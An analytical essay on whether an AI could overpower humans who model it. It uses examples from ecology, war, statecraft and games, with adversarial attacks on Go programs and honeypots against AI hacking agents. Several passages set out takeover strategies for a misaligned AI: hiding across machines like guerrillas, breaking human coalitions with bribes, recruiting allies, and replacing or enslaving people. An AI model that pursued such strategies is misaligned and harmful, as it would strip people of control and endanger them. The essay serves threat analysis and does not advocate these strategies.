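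Across 4,238 trials with 19 species, animals were twice as likely to run from human voices as from lions, and they left the waterhole 40% sooner. In 18 of the 19 species, animals ran more often or left faster when they heard people. Experiments elsewhere have had similar results. According to *Fear of the human 'super predator' in native marsupials and introduced deer*, animals in such studies were typically about 2.1 times as likely to flee, or to flee faster, from human voices as from leopards, bears, wolves or other predators.

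When the elephants heard lions, they sometimes bunched together, and some charged the loudspeaker and attacked it. They never did this when they heard people; they just left. Adult elephants can drive off lions but not armed humans, so their defence suited the threat.

This is still far from predicting what people intend. Calm conversation frightened the animals more than gunshots or barking dogs, even though those are better signs that someone is hunting. Zanette and colleagues think wildlife treats the mere presence of humans as the danger, and may not distinguish a tourist from a poacher.

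The fear is useful to the animals but also makes them easy to steer. Hunters around Kruger use barking dogs to drive prey towards men with weapons, and people have driven game in similar ways since prehistory. Zanette and colleagues point out that recorded human voices have kept wildlife out of several square kilometres for up to 16 weeks, and suggest using the recordings to keep rhinoceroses away from poachers. Here humans find a predictable mistake in another creature's world model and exploit it, as the passivity objection expects people to do to an AI.

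Some animals correct this mistake. In *Wolves respond differently to human cues as they expand into urban landscapes*, wolves reacted fearfully to 81% of recordings of human voices and 39% of recordings of birds, but they became less fearful the more recordings they heard. They could learn that a voice was harmless, but they would have learned the same thing from a hunter who played recordings for a month before coming with a gun.

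### Survivors of the last attack

Evolution can also be fast. Houseflies in several countries could survive the insecticide DDT within a few years of its first widespread use in the 1940s. Warfarin came into use as a rat poison around 1950, and resistant rats had appeared in Scotland by the end of the decade. Several hundred species of insects and mites now resist at least one pesticide.

A simple calculation shows why resistance can spread suddenly. Suppose that one insect in a million already carries a gene that protects it completely, that its offspring inherit the protection, and that a spray kills 99% of the others. Each spraying then makes resistant insects a hundred times more common relative to the rest. They are about one in 10,000 after the first spraying, one in 100 after the second and half the population after the third. A more effective spray fails sooner. If it killed 99.9%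 of the others, resistant insects would be half the population after two sprayings, and the farmer would see two excellent results followed by a failure.

No insect worked out how the poison acted or when the farmer would spray. Yet the farmer's method became useless because he relied on it, as it might have against a clever opponent. Wiener had noticed this resemblance in germs.

Elephants reproduce far more slowly, but something similar happened to them during the Mozambican Civil War of 1977 to 1992. Armies on both sides killed elephants in Gorongosa National Park for their ivory, and the population there fell from 2,542 in 1972 to 242 in 2000. *Ivory poaching and the rapid evolution of tusklessness in African elephants* (Campbell-Staton, Arnold and colleagues, 2021) uses old film footage and recent surveys to compare females before and after the war. The share without tusks rose from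 18.5% to 50.9%.

A population that shrinks this much can change by chance, but an increase this large almost never happened when Campbell-Staton and colleagues simulated the decline with all females equally likely to survive. They estimate that tuskless females were about five times as likely to survive as females with tusks. For example, suppose that 185 of 1,000 females have no tusks. If 20% of those and 4% of the others survive, 37 tuskless females and about 33 with tusks remain, and the tuskless share rises from 18.5% to just over half.

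Among females born after the war, 33% had no tusks, a lower share than among the survivors but well above the level before the war. This suggests that the trait is inherited. The pattern in families fits a gene on the X chromosome that prevents tusks in females and kills males before birth. About half the daughters of tuskless mothers had tusks, and about two-thirds of these mothers' young calves were female, as expected if half their sons had died.

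Tusklessness became common among the elephants within about a generation, but by then the population had fallen by 90%, and the trait does them serious harm. Evolution could spread the trait only because some elephants already lacked tusks, and it could not prepare them for poachers who later wanted something else, such as their meat or hides.

### Two billion sparrows

People's mistaken models of nature can have terrible results even if nothing is trying to exploit the mistake. In 1955 farmers told Mao Zedong that sparrows ate their grain, and he put sparrows on a list of four pests for China to eliminate, along with flies, mosquitoes and rats. He went ahead even though the biologist Zhu Xi warned him that sparrows also eat insects. Zhu told him that Frederick the Great of Prussia had tried to get rid of sparrows in 1744, suffered outbreaks of pests and had to bring sparrows in from abroad.

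In 1958 and 1959, people destroyed sparrows' nests, smashed their eggs, and banged pots and pans to keep the birds in the air until they dropped from exhaustion. The campaign killed about two billion sparrows. But insects can make up 70–80% of what young sparrows eat, and without the birds the insects multiplied and stripped the leaves from trees in many cities.

Frank, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Campaigning for Extinction*, estimate how much the campaign against sparrows contributed to the famine of 1959 to 1961, in which between 16.5 and 45 million people died. Nobody had counted the sparrows in each county beforehand, so they used an ecological model to estimate how well each county suited sparrows. Before the campaign, counties that suited sparrows had no better or worse harvests than others. Afterwards, rice yields fell by an extra 5.3% and wheat yields by an extra 8.7% for each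 standard deviation (a measure of how much counties typically differ) of increase in suitability. Yields of sweet potatoes, which grow underground and are safer from crop-eating insects, rose more in the counties that suited sparrows.

Frank and colleagues attribute about a fifth of the national fall in crop yields, and nearly two million deaths, to the killing of the sparrows. These are estimates from a working paper, and the campaign coincided with the Great Leap Forward, which disrupted farming in many other ways. But the pattern remained when they accounted for steel production, farm machinery, livestock and grain quotas.

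Along with the insects, the state's grain quotas contributed to those deaths. The state took a fixed quota from each county, and it raised the quotas in the counties that had lost the most from the campaign. Frank and colleagues think officials expected harvests there to improve once the sparrows were gone, so the same mistaken belief led to both the crop losses and the higher quotas.

The locusts and planthoppers would have multiplied wherever the sparrows disappeared, whatever the reason, and did not know that anyone had made a mistake. In the earlier calculation, a plan in a passive environment ran into gaps in the planner's world model only by chance, but that chance depends on how much of the world the plan changes. A plan to kill every sparrow in the country could hardly avoid running into a gap in the planners' knowledge of what sparrows eat. VoxDev says that the idea was not irrational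 on its face, and that the catastrophe came from failing to anticipate its indirect effects.

A rival that wanted the harvests to fail would also have hidden the cause, for example by paying someone to tell Mao that too few sparrows had been killed. The insects stripped the trees in plain sight, and by November 1959 the Chinese Academy of Sciences had sent Mao a report on the harms and benefits of sparrows. In March 1960 he replaced sparrows with bedbugs on the list of pests. China reportedly imported 250,000 sparrows from the Soviet Union, though that figure is hard to confirm, and rice and wheat yields gradually recovered.

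### Reaction without foresight

The objection's premise therefore needs correcting, because most of the living world was a reactive environment. Some species reacted well enough to make an effective method of attack much less useful within a few years. But none of these reactions began before the attack. The whales changed their behavior after whalers had reached their waters, and tuskless elephants became common after poachers had shot most of the elephants with tusks. Whales that fled upwind may have anticipated a boat's movements over the next few minutes, but they could not anticipate a voyage the following year.

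Some animals deceive others. A plover drags its wing as if it were broken to lure a predator away from its nest. Jays sometimes move their hidden food if another bird saw them hide it, which may mean they have some idea of what the other bird knows. But each of these tricks serves a single encounter, and no animal could deliberately lose a few small contests to humans to make them overconfident before a large one.

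Species also help one another in limited ways. Many animals listen to the alarm calls of other species. *Differential weighting of lion vocalizations and oxpecker alarm calls in giraffes* describes an experiment in which researchers played the alarm calls of oxpeckers, birds that perch on large mammals, to 35 giraffes. But listening to another species' warnings is very different from forming an alliance with it, and nothing suggests that species ever combined against humans. Humans, however, recruited dogs, horses and falcons to hunt other animals, somewhat as Cortés recruited the Tlaxcalans.

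The objection still holds after this correction, because it requires only that other species did not predict human plans and act on those predictions, which still seems to be true. But the correction changes the explanation of why humans won. If speed was decisive, an AI that could change its methods much faster than people could respond might beat them even though they modelled it. The objection would then depend on whether human institutions could respond quickly enough.

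Differences within the biosphere give the objection some extra support. Humans have had the most control over large animals that breed slowly, and the least over insects, rats and germs, whose populations change fastest. China's campaign nearly eliminated the sparrows, but the country still has flies, mosquitoes and rats. If faster reaction makes a species harder to control, people should be harder still, since they can learn from a single written warning. But small animals are also more numerous, better hidden and quicker to replace their losses, which would protect them even if they never adapted.

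The correction matters least for an AI that makes a single attempt to take control, because an opponent who only reacts suffers the first attack at full strength. Whalers harpooned whales at the highest rate when they first arrived in a region, and the first spraying of a field works best. People who modelled an AI could prepare for its first move, but no other species is known to have prepared for a first attack by humans.

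## How stronger sides fare against opponents who adapt

The record of war beyond the famous conquests suggests that weaker sides win fairly often, but how much this bears on the passivity objection depends heavily on why they win.

### Two centuries of unequal wars

In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft (2001) started from a standard list of wars since 1800 that averaged at least 1,000 battle deaths a year. He measured each side's strength by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the stronger side's figure because powerful states usually have commitments elsewhere. He kept the wars in which the halved figure was still at least five times the weaker side's. In 1965 the United States had 194 million people and armed forces of about 2.5 million, against North Vietnam's 19 million and 256,000. Even after the halving, the United States had an advantage of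 about 50 to 1.

The weaker side won nearly 30% of these wars. Its share of wins rose from about 12% in the first half of the nineteenth century to around half after 1950. Every war on the list met the same threshold for how much stronger one side was, so strength alone can't explain the change.

Arreguín-Toft argues that the outcome of a war between unequal sides depends on whether their strategies match. A direct strategy targets the enemy's armed forces. An indirect one tries to break the enemy's will, which for the weaker side means guerrilla warfare and for the stronger side means attacks on civilians. The stronger side won 76% of the time when both used the same kind of strategy, but the weaker side won 63% of the time when they used opposite kinds. Wars with opposite strategies also lasted longer, averaging 4.9 years rather than 2.7, and a long war hurts a government that has promised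 its public a quick victory.

The Vietnam War seems to support the passivity objection, because the weaker side could study its enemy before choosing how to fight. North Vietnam's leaders analysed their early battles with American units and concluded that the Americans would destroy almost any force that met them in the open. North Vietnamese soldiers began fighting so close to American units that the Americans could not use their artillery and aircraft, and the leaders moved more resources into guerrilla war.

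But the 63% comes from a small number of wars. The shares that Arreguín-Toft gives for each period imply that the two sides used opposite approaches in only about 22 of some 170 wars, and that the weaker side won about 14 of these. It also won about 35 of the wars in which both sides used the same approach, so choosing the opposite approach cannot explain most of its victories.

Some of those victories were hardly upsets. The list includes the Second Opium War and the Sino-Japanese War of 1894–95 as defeats for the stronger side, which must mean China. China had far more people, but Britain, France and Japan had better ships and guns. A measure based on headcount would also make Cortés the weaker side. Victories like these support the reply that superior technology can overcome resistance, even though the 30% seems to show the opposite.

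The data have other problems. Arreguín-Toft counts stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side, and assigns a single type to wars with several phases. Souva (2007), reviewing the later book in *Arreguín-Toft, Ivan. How the Weak Win Wars*, points out that terrain, technology and the type of government influence which strategy a side chooses, and may also influence who wins. He adds that the results don't show how often guerrilla warfare failed.

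Lindley and Schildkraut found that the side that started a war won more than 70% of the time before 1900 but only about a third of the time since 1945. That side isn't always the stronger one, but the comparison is useful because an AI that tried to take control would be starting the fight. Governments presumably expect to win the wars they start, which means many of them must have misjudged their opponents.

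### Wars the stronger side could afford to lose

Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, explains these defeats differently. Guerrillas in a colony cannot invade the country that rules them, so the war is total for them but limited for their enemy, whose people have other uses for the money and do not want to die fighting. At the height of the Vietnam War, American troops there made up less than 0.25% of the American population. The French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954 involved only 3% of France's forces in Indochina, but it left the government politically unable to continue. In Algeria, the French army crushed the rebels' network in the capital, but France still gave up the country a few years later.

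Arreguín-Toft agrees with Mack that long wars wear down support at home. But he objects that powerful states often care intensely about small wars, and that unequal interest in the outcome can't explain why weaker sides win more often than they used to.

To the extent that Mack is right, these defeats are poor evidence about AI. An AI would have no voters or conscripts, and it could not safely withdraw after losing if people would shut it down for trying to take control. The weaker side's methods also depend on the enemy's restraint, because guerrillas leave their farms and families in enemy hands. When Boer commanders in South Africa met in March 1900, they were closely divided over whether to fight on, and their faith in British decency decided the question in favor of fighting. The British put Boer civilians in concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died, and the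 Boers surrendered in 1902.

The Russian conquest of the Caucasus is an even clearer case. Muslim fighters known as Murids ambushed Russian columns in the beech forests of Chechnya and vanished before the Russians could respond. They exploited this weakness in the Russian way of fighting for decades. But the Russians felled the forests, brought up heavy artillery and had destroyed the Murids' mountain strongholds by 1859.

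Restraint does not explain every defeat. In 1896 an Italian army attacked the Ethiopians at Adwa using a map that mislabeled a hill, so one brigade marched miles ahead of the others. Informants, at least one of whom was probably working for the Ethiopians, had encouraged the Italian general to think that much of the Ethiopian army was away looking for food. In fact the whole army was there, and it heavily outnumbered the Italians and destroyed their force. Adwa is very close to what the passivity objection predicts. But Italy invaded again in 1935 and won, using aircraft and poison gas.

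People might instead be the stronger side at the start of a conflict with an AI, since they would have the armies. An AI hidden on thousands of machines could avoid open confrontation and wait, as guerrillas do. If people did not believe their survival was at stake, they might then be less willing to fight than the AI, because fighting it would mean switching off computers they relied on.

### Rulers who counted windows

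*Seeing Like a State* (1998), by the political scientist James C. Scott, is the best-known source on how a ruler with a crude world model keeps control after winning it. Early modern rulers often did not know who their subjects were, what land they held or how much it yielded. Their officials made surveys and registers that recorded little beyond what the state needed to tax and conscript people.

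One of Scott's examples is the French tax on doors and windows, which began in 1798. Bigger houses generally have more openings, so an assessor could estimate a household's wealth by counting them from the street. Householders responded by blocking up windows and building new houses with as few as possible.

If a house has ten openings taxed at one franc each, the owner can save four francs by blocking four of them. The government can then raise the rate to 1.67 francs and collect ten francs again, while the family is left with less light. Scott writes that the state could recover its losses in much this way, while the damage to the health of country people lasted for more than a century.

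The householders had found and exploited a gap in the state's model of houses, as the passivity objection would lead us to expect. The state didn't need to close the gap, because it could change the tax rate more easily than people could rebuild their walls, and it had the power to make them pay.

Scott finds something similar on a far larger scale in Soviet collective farming. Peasants slaughtered their animals rather than hand them over, and later worked hardest on small private plots. The collective farms produced food poorly, but they made it much easier for officials to monitor the countryside and take its grain, and the state kept control there for about sixty years.

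Scott also argues that official plans often work only because people quietly make up for what the plans leave out. Workers can nearly halt a factory by following every rule exactly. Subjects therefore have power over a ruler who misunderstands their work. They have mostly used it to make their lives easier, which a state can tolerate.

These cases are better evidence for the inference from human dominance than the conquests are, because the rulers' models stayed crude for a long time while their subjects exploited the models' flaws every day. But these rulers already had armies, police and tax collectors, and those officials were also people, who could recognise a bricked-up window.

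### Threats, deals and alliances

People can exploit an opponent's mistakes, but they can also use its correct predictions, which a rock slope can't do. If a commander knows that a rival general will burn the only bridge as soon as he attacks, he may decide not to attack. The general has then influenced him without finding any error in his predictions.

A threat works only if the other side understands and believes it, and a crude world model can prevent that. Say an AI gains 4 by trading with people and 10 by stealing from them, but ends up with a net loss of 8 if they punish the theft. Stealing is the better choice only if the chance of punishment is below one in three. If the real chance is 90%, an AI that knows this will trade. An AI that believes the chance is 20% will steal, expecting an average gain of 6.4 when the real average is a loss of 6.2. The theft also harms people, so a gap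 in an AI's world model can hurt the defenders if it concerns what they are willing to do.

American threats failed in Vietnam. From 1965 to 1968 the United States bombed the North to make its leaders stop supporting the war in the South, assuming that enough pain would change their minds. According to Arreguín-Toft, the bombing never made them consider changing their aims.

Opponents can also bargain, unless the game is zero-sum. In that case no deal can benefit both sides, so minimax play is the natural approach. Most conflicts aren't zero-sum, because both sides lose something by fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that there is therefore usually some agreement that both sides would prefer to a war. For example, an AI and a group of people might be competing for resources worth 100. The AI would win a fight 90% of the time,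 and each side would lose 15 by fighting, whoever won. On average, the AI would gain 75 from a fight and the people would lose 5. Both would do better if they agreed to split the resources, with 80 for the AI and 20 for the people.

Fearon also explained why such agreements fail. If the AI expects to be much stronger next year, people have little reason to trust its promise to leave them their 20. They may prefer to fight now, while they still have some chance of winning, even though both sides would have gained from a deal that held.

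People can also form coalitions, as no other species has done against humans. Four states with a strength of 1 each can beat a state with a strength of 3 if they fight together, but will lose if they fight it one at a time. Yet each would rather let the others do the fighting. In ancient China, six states allied several times against the growing power of Qin. Qin broke the alliances with bribes and separate deals, then conquered the six one after another between 230 and 221 BC. It paid the chief minister of Qi to keep his country out of the war, and took Qi last. A coalition of European powers did remove Napoleon, but only after he had defeated several earlier ones. An AI could try Qin's methods, and recruit human allies as Cortés did.

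### Trading with a superintelligence

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, asks how much bargaining power people would keep as an AI grew stronger. The AI in his model is far more capable than any human and cares nothing about human welfare. It needs zinc to make paperclips, and can either buy it from the people who own it or steal it. Thompson analyses four games, each of which puts people in a worse position than the last.

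| The AI's position | What people can do | When the AI holds back | What people get |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can punish it | Punish theft | When punishing it costs people less than putting up with the theft | Payment for their zinc |
| Too strong to punish, but with rivals | Move some production to a rival's territory | When it cares enough about the future | They lose part of their zinc |
| Too strong to punish, with no rivals | Produce less | When it cares enough about the future | They lose part of their zinc |
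| Too strong to punish, with only one chance to take anything | Produce only what they need for themselves | When it can wait a short time for zinc it has paid for | Payment in advance |

In the second and third games, the AI interacts with people over and over again. It can take everything now and get less in every later round, because people have fled or have stopped bothering to produce much. Or it can take a moderate share every time, like a ruler who taxes his subjects. It prefers the moderate share if

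δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

where S is what it gets by taking everything, s is what it gets in each later round after doing so, and T is the moderate share. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is how much it values a gain in the next round compared with the same gain now. If S is 10, s is 2 and T is 6, the AI will settle for the moderate share as long as δ is at least 0.5.

The fourth game draws on the economist Peter Leeson's work on banditry in precolonial Africa. An AI cannot steal zinc that nobody has produced yet. If people produce only enough for themselves, stealing gains the AI little, so it does better to pay in advance for more. It will do so if the discounted value of the trade is at least what it could get by ignoring people.

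Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can occur only if people cannot punish the AI, they have nowhere to go, and the AI is short-sighted. He therefore warns that designing AIs to care only about the short term, which some researchers have proposed as a safety measure, could make powerful ones more destructive.

Thompson's model is useful because it accepts much of what pessimists assume, and the AI in it still has reasons for restraint. But it leaves out the possibility that the AI could replace people. Suppose that by giving up 50 once, the AI could install machines that gave it 7 in every later round, instead of the 6 it takes from people. An AI with a δ of 0.9 would not do so, because the extra 1 per round is worth only 9 to it today. An AI with a δ of 0.99 values the same gain at 99, so the patience that protects people in the model would lead it to replace them.

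Thompson replies in part that people would keep a comparative advantage. Even if the AI were better at everything, its time would be more valuable elsewhere, so it would leave simple work to people. But horses had a comparative advantage too, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about three million by 1960. Horses could still pull a plough, but the work was no longer worth the land and feed they needed.

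Another weakness of the fourth game is that the AI cannot force people to work by threatening them, though Thompson discusses slavery elsewhere in the paper and expects a patient AI to keep its slaves healthy enough to be productive. He also says people's welfare gets worse with each game, but under his own payoffs they do better when the AI pays in advance than when it taxes them.

His AI also predicts people correctly. An AI's self-interest protects people only if the AI knows what serves its interests. One with a crude world model might take too much because it overestimated what people could produce, as Chinese officials did when they raised grain quotas after the sparrow campaign.

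### Living alongside something stronger

A broader argument for optimism is that powerful creatures rarely wipe each other out, and that there is no reason to expect anything different between people and a powerful AI, even a misaligned one (one whose goals conflict with its makers'). Creatures may instead settle into mutualism, where each side benefits from the other, as beekeepers and bees do. They may avoid conflict because each side would lose more by fighting than it would gain, which is why rival gangs often divide up a city. Or the stronger side may be indifferent, as people are to most plankton. Greater ability would make it easier for the AI to destroy people, but also easier to cooperate with them or keep out of their way.

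Most of the examples involve creatures that don't want the same things. People and plankton, for instance, don't compete for land. The relevant cases are those where the stronger side wanted what the weaker side had, and in those the weaker side has fared much worse.

In November 1835, about 900 Māori from two tribes sailed to the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, where about 1,700 Moriori lived. The Moriori had a long-standing law against killing, and they met in council and decided to keep it rather than fight. Although peaceful alternatives were available, the invaders killed about 300 Moriori and enslaved the rest. By 1862 only 101 Moriori were left.

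Mutualism can also end when the stronger side's needs change. Around the Great Lakes, European fur traders depended on Native hunters for generations. Native nations could play the French and British off against each other, much as people do with rival AIs in Thompson's second game. France lost its territory there in 1763, Britain stopped supporting its Native allies after 1815, and American settlers wanted land more than furs. In the 1830s the United States government forced tens of thousands of Native people to move west.

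Greater ability changes the odds. One of the argument's own premises is that powerful groups often avoid fights because weaker ones can hurt them, so an AI that people could not hurt would have less reason to avoid one. Humans lived with smallpox for thousands of years because they had no way to get rid of it, then eradicated it once they had a good vaccine and the organisation to deliver it everywhere.

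The argument shows that a powerful AI would not necessarily exterminate people. But the inference from human dominance is about control, and people would already have lost control if an AI taxed them, farmed them or kept them like bees.

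## Whether people find and use gaps in capable AI systems

Wars are messy evidence because the winners usually had several advantages at once. Games and computer security offer cleaner tests. In both, people have studied capable AI systems in order to beat them, and someone has counted how often they succeeded.

### A ring of stones

In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one, and Go programs soon became far stronger than any human player. By 2022 the strongest one anyone could download was KataGo, which had learned mainly by playing against itself. KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning. It then searches possible continuations, and it plays better when it examines more positions.

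Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. The program played KataGo repeatedly, while KataGo was kept fixed and did not learn from the games. It could also run a copy of KataGo's network to predict how KataGo would answer each move. Because the program began by playing at random, they matched it first with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it on to stronger ones whenever it was winning often enough.

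A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the attacking program first learned to set up positions in which KataGo passed while KataGo was still behind under the scoring rules in use. This won 99.9% of games against KataGo's network playing without search. Finding this weakness took about 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. Wang's team then added a simple rule about when KataGo could pass, and the attacking program lost all of its next 1,000 games. The team trained it again, against the protected version, and it found a much more serious weakness.

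Players of Go take turns placing stones on a grid. The stones never move, but a player captures a connected group, removing it from the board, by filling every empty point next to it. The attacking program places a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it with a ring, and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo doesn't defend the ring because its network rates the ring as safe, so the attacker fills the last empty points next to it and captures the whole ring at once.

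KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. A human player could easily see the trap and avoid it.

The attacking program won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. It won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost and let it examine a billion possibilities in each, but it still chose a losing move every time. Faster thinking, which MIRI counts among an AI's main advantages, helped KataGo less than one might expect, because the search relied on the same network that had misjudged the ring.

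The attacker itself plays Go badly. It ranked only as a novice on a public Go server and lost to a beginner on the research team. One of the team's Go experts, Kellin Pelrine, then learned the trick from its game records and used it without help from a computer. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on the server, a version of KataGo. He also beat that program after giving it nine free stones at the start, a handicap that would let a professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the trick against several other Go programs.

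KataGo's ring problem is a real example of the difference between errors that arise by chance and errors that an opponent brings about. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals practised with it, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited this weakness before. It apparently did KataGo very little harm in ordinary games, but KataGo lost nearly every game in which an opponent steered for it.

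In every practice game, KataGo faced an opponent that was trying to win, so its training environment was not passive. But the opponent was KataGo itself, which misjudged rings in the same way and so never tried to exploit them. An AI that had always practised against opponents could therefore still have the weakness that the passivity objection describes, if those opponents were too similar to it.

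### Three repairs

KataGo's developer, David Wu, began a repair in December 2022 by starting about one in 1,250 of KataGo's practice games from a position with a ring in it. By May 2023 the attacking program almost never won. Wang and colleagues then gave the attacking program about 50% more training, and it won 47% of 400 games against the repaired KataGo.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this repair and two other repairs. A new ring attack won 65% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo. Wu added positions from that attack to the practice games, but another attacker, which built a bigger and longer ring, still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version while KataGo examined more than 65,000 positions per move.

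One of their attackers, which did not use a ring, induced KataGo to give up two stones needlessly. KataGo then needed to capture a stone back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position prevented it. This attack won 91% of games when KataGo searched only a little, and worked less well when KataGo searched more.

For the second repair, Tseng's team set up an arms race, which made KataGo harder to beat but not safe. Over nine rounds, a copy of KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker, and the attacker then learned to beat the improved copy. The final KataGo beat all the earlier attackers most of the time, but the last attacker still won 42% of games against it, even when KataGo searched heavily. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train the defended program, won 81% of games when KataGo did a modest amount of search and 4% when it did eight times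 as much.

The third repair changed the type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, and Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a way of judging groups that fails for large ones. Tseng and colleagues trained a strong Go program on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. An attacker adapted to this program won 78% of games, again with a ring. They now think the most likely cause of the weakness is learning by self-play.

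Human players see only slight differences between the rings and find them all about equally easy to deal with. The networks learned to deal with each ring they had practised on but did not learn the general idea. Wu, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, a forum post about the study, likewise described several of the supposedly new attacks as the same ring attack.

This favours the side looking for gaps. Tseng and colleagues found that blocking any one known attack took little computing, and in their arms race the attacker used 18 times as much computing as the defender. But an opponent needs only one variation the program has not practised against. Human experts managed to carry out several of the attacks on the repaired programs by hand.

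### A champion with two extra stones

KataGo's most recent well-known defeat came in a handicap match. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one in Seoul. He placed two stones on the board before KataGo's first move, which gave him a lead of about 18 points. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), Shin had studied the program for months, and many experts thought even one win would be a good result for him.

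He lost the first. He had planned to avoid fighting and protect his lead, and had prepared for the moves he expected from KataGo, but its second move was one that people seldom play. Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that Shin said afterwards the move may have lost the program about a point, but that it made a month of his preparation useless.

In the second game Shin left less room for surprises. He steered KataGo into a standard opening sequence of more than 50 moves, which professionals know well because AlphaGo made it popular. According to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*, this settled about a quarter of the board within roughly five minutes. titotal had done much the same against Stockfish by trading off pieces. Shin then broke his own rule by starting a fight in the centre, and Korea JoongAng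 Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* credits that attack with securing his advantage. He won by 4.5 points and won the third game by 11.5.

The conditions helped Shin. According to the Chinese newspaper report *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026), KataGo had only 20 seconds for each move and had to stop computing while Shin was thinking. Shin had five hours per game, plus 30 seconds a move after that. He told reporters he could not claim that he could consistently beat KataGo with two stones.

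Shin said that KataGo does not take desperate risks even when it is behind, which he considered a weakness. But the newspaper accounts describe good ordinary play by a very strong player who started ahead, not a trick that would win nearly every time. Pelrine is a much weaker player than Shin, yet he gave a version of KataGo nine stones and won. That version, unlike Shin's opponent, had not been trained against the ring attack, but the comparison suggests that knowing about a gap can help a player far more than skill at the game.

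### Repairs overnight

In January 2017, four of the world's best poker professionals tried and failed to find gaps in Libratus, a program built by Tuomas Sandholm and Noam Brown at Carnegie Mellon University. They played it at heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker in which players can bet as much as they have. The professionals had some reason for hope, because humans had beaten the university's previous program, Claudico, in 2015. According to Communications of the ACM, Sandholm and his students scrapped Claudico and started again.

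Libratus and the professionals played 120,000 hands of poker over 20 days. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* reports that the program finished ahead by $1,766,250 in chips, or about $14.70 a hand, in a game where the larger of the two compulsory bets was $100. A lead of this size over so many hands is very unlikely to be due to luck.

The professionals used the approach recommended in the passivity objection. They compared notes and tried unusual bets to find ones that Libratus handled badly. Gaps existed because the game is too large for any computer to solve completely. Libratus had prepared its basic strategy for a simplified game with only some of the possible bet sizes, and early in a hand it rounded any other bet to a similar size from that game. A player who found a size for which this rounding worked badly could gain a little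 each time she used it.

But each night Libratus identified the unfamiliar bets that its professional opponents had made most often and worked out better answers to them, so it first closed the gaps they were using most. Carnegie Mellon University describes this as fixing potential weaknesses during the competition.

Go and poker both have fixed rules that the programs know completely, so the rules alone cannot explain why people beat KataGo and lost to Libratus. But those rules did make Libratus's method possible. Its designers aimed for minimax play, which protects a player even from an opponent who knows the strategy, and approximated it with a method that reduces regret over a huge number of practice hands. Nobody could do this for a contest whose possible moves are impossible to list. An idealised form of KataGo's self-play would also lead to minimax play, but in practice self-play did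 not fix the ring problem.

The timing of repairs differed as well. The KataGo that Wang and colleagues attacked stayed the same throughout, while Libratus changed every night.

The professionals also had a harder job. They had no copy of Libratus to practise on, and each of them played only about 30,000 hands against it. A Go player can see exactly which stones she has captured and how, but a poker player may win a hand because she has found a real weakness or because she had better cards, and it can take thousands of hands to tell which. Carnegie Mellon did not release Libratus, so outsiders could not train a program against it as Wang's team did against KataGo. Four experts could not beat Libratus in 20 days, but it may still have had gaps that a more thorough search would have found.

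OpenAI Five, a program that played the team video game Dota 2, is an intermediate case. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, and OpenAI then let the public play against it for a few days. It lost 42 of 7,257 games, or about 0.6%. Twenty-nine teams shared those 42 wins, so most of them must have won only once. But one team reportedly won ten games in a row, which suggests it had found a method rather than been lucky. OpenAI retired the program before anyone could find out how many other teams could have learned to do the same.

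These three programs are from an earlier period, and each could play only one game. The AI systems that might threaten people now are more general, and some can already break into computers.

### Bait for AI attackers

An AI agent that attacks a computer network uses a language model to read each machine's responses and decide what to try next. Defenders have long used decoys against human intruders, such as honeypots, which are fake machines or services, and honeytokens, which are fake passwords or keys. Honest users have no reason to touch either, so anyone who does is probably an intruder.

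In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) designed decoys that exploit language models' biases, their limited memory and the way they break text into pieces. They report that they could hide valuable machines behind misleading text, get an agent to give itself away by taking a fake credential, and trap it in a loop. They tested individual tricks on prepared texts and also ran complete attacks on 11 practice machines of the kind used in hacking contests.

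Attackers have adapted since then. The first honeypots of this kind, in late 2024, planted hidden instructions for the agent to obey. According to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), developers increasingly train models to resist such instructions, and some attacking agents can now detect likely honeypots and skip them. Defenders have responded with systems that create fake files and services during an attack, tailored to what the agent has done so far.

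Newer AI models can still be deceived, though for different reasons than humans, according to *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper by Prinos, Brush and Denton of the security company Horizon3.ai. They compared 10,962 decisions by 21 models from ten providers with those of 47 people who test security by attacking it. The company has a commercial interest in the subject. The study also used a series of separate decisions, which is easier to study than a real attack, in which an agent can go back and check what it has found.

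*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites a finding by Prinos and colleagues that agents keep acting on traps they say they have recognised. A human burglar who recognised a trap would presumably leave it alone. In such a case the agent's world model may be correct even though its behaviour is wrong, so defenders may be able to exploit more than its wrong predictions.

In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) ran a small experiment that shows how much the position of decoys matters. A mock service held records behind a secret key, which one of its pages leaked by mistake. Ghifiardi set decoys nearby and let an AI agent attack. The agent ignored every decoy, read the real key and copied the records in six requests.

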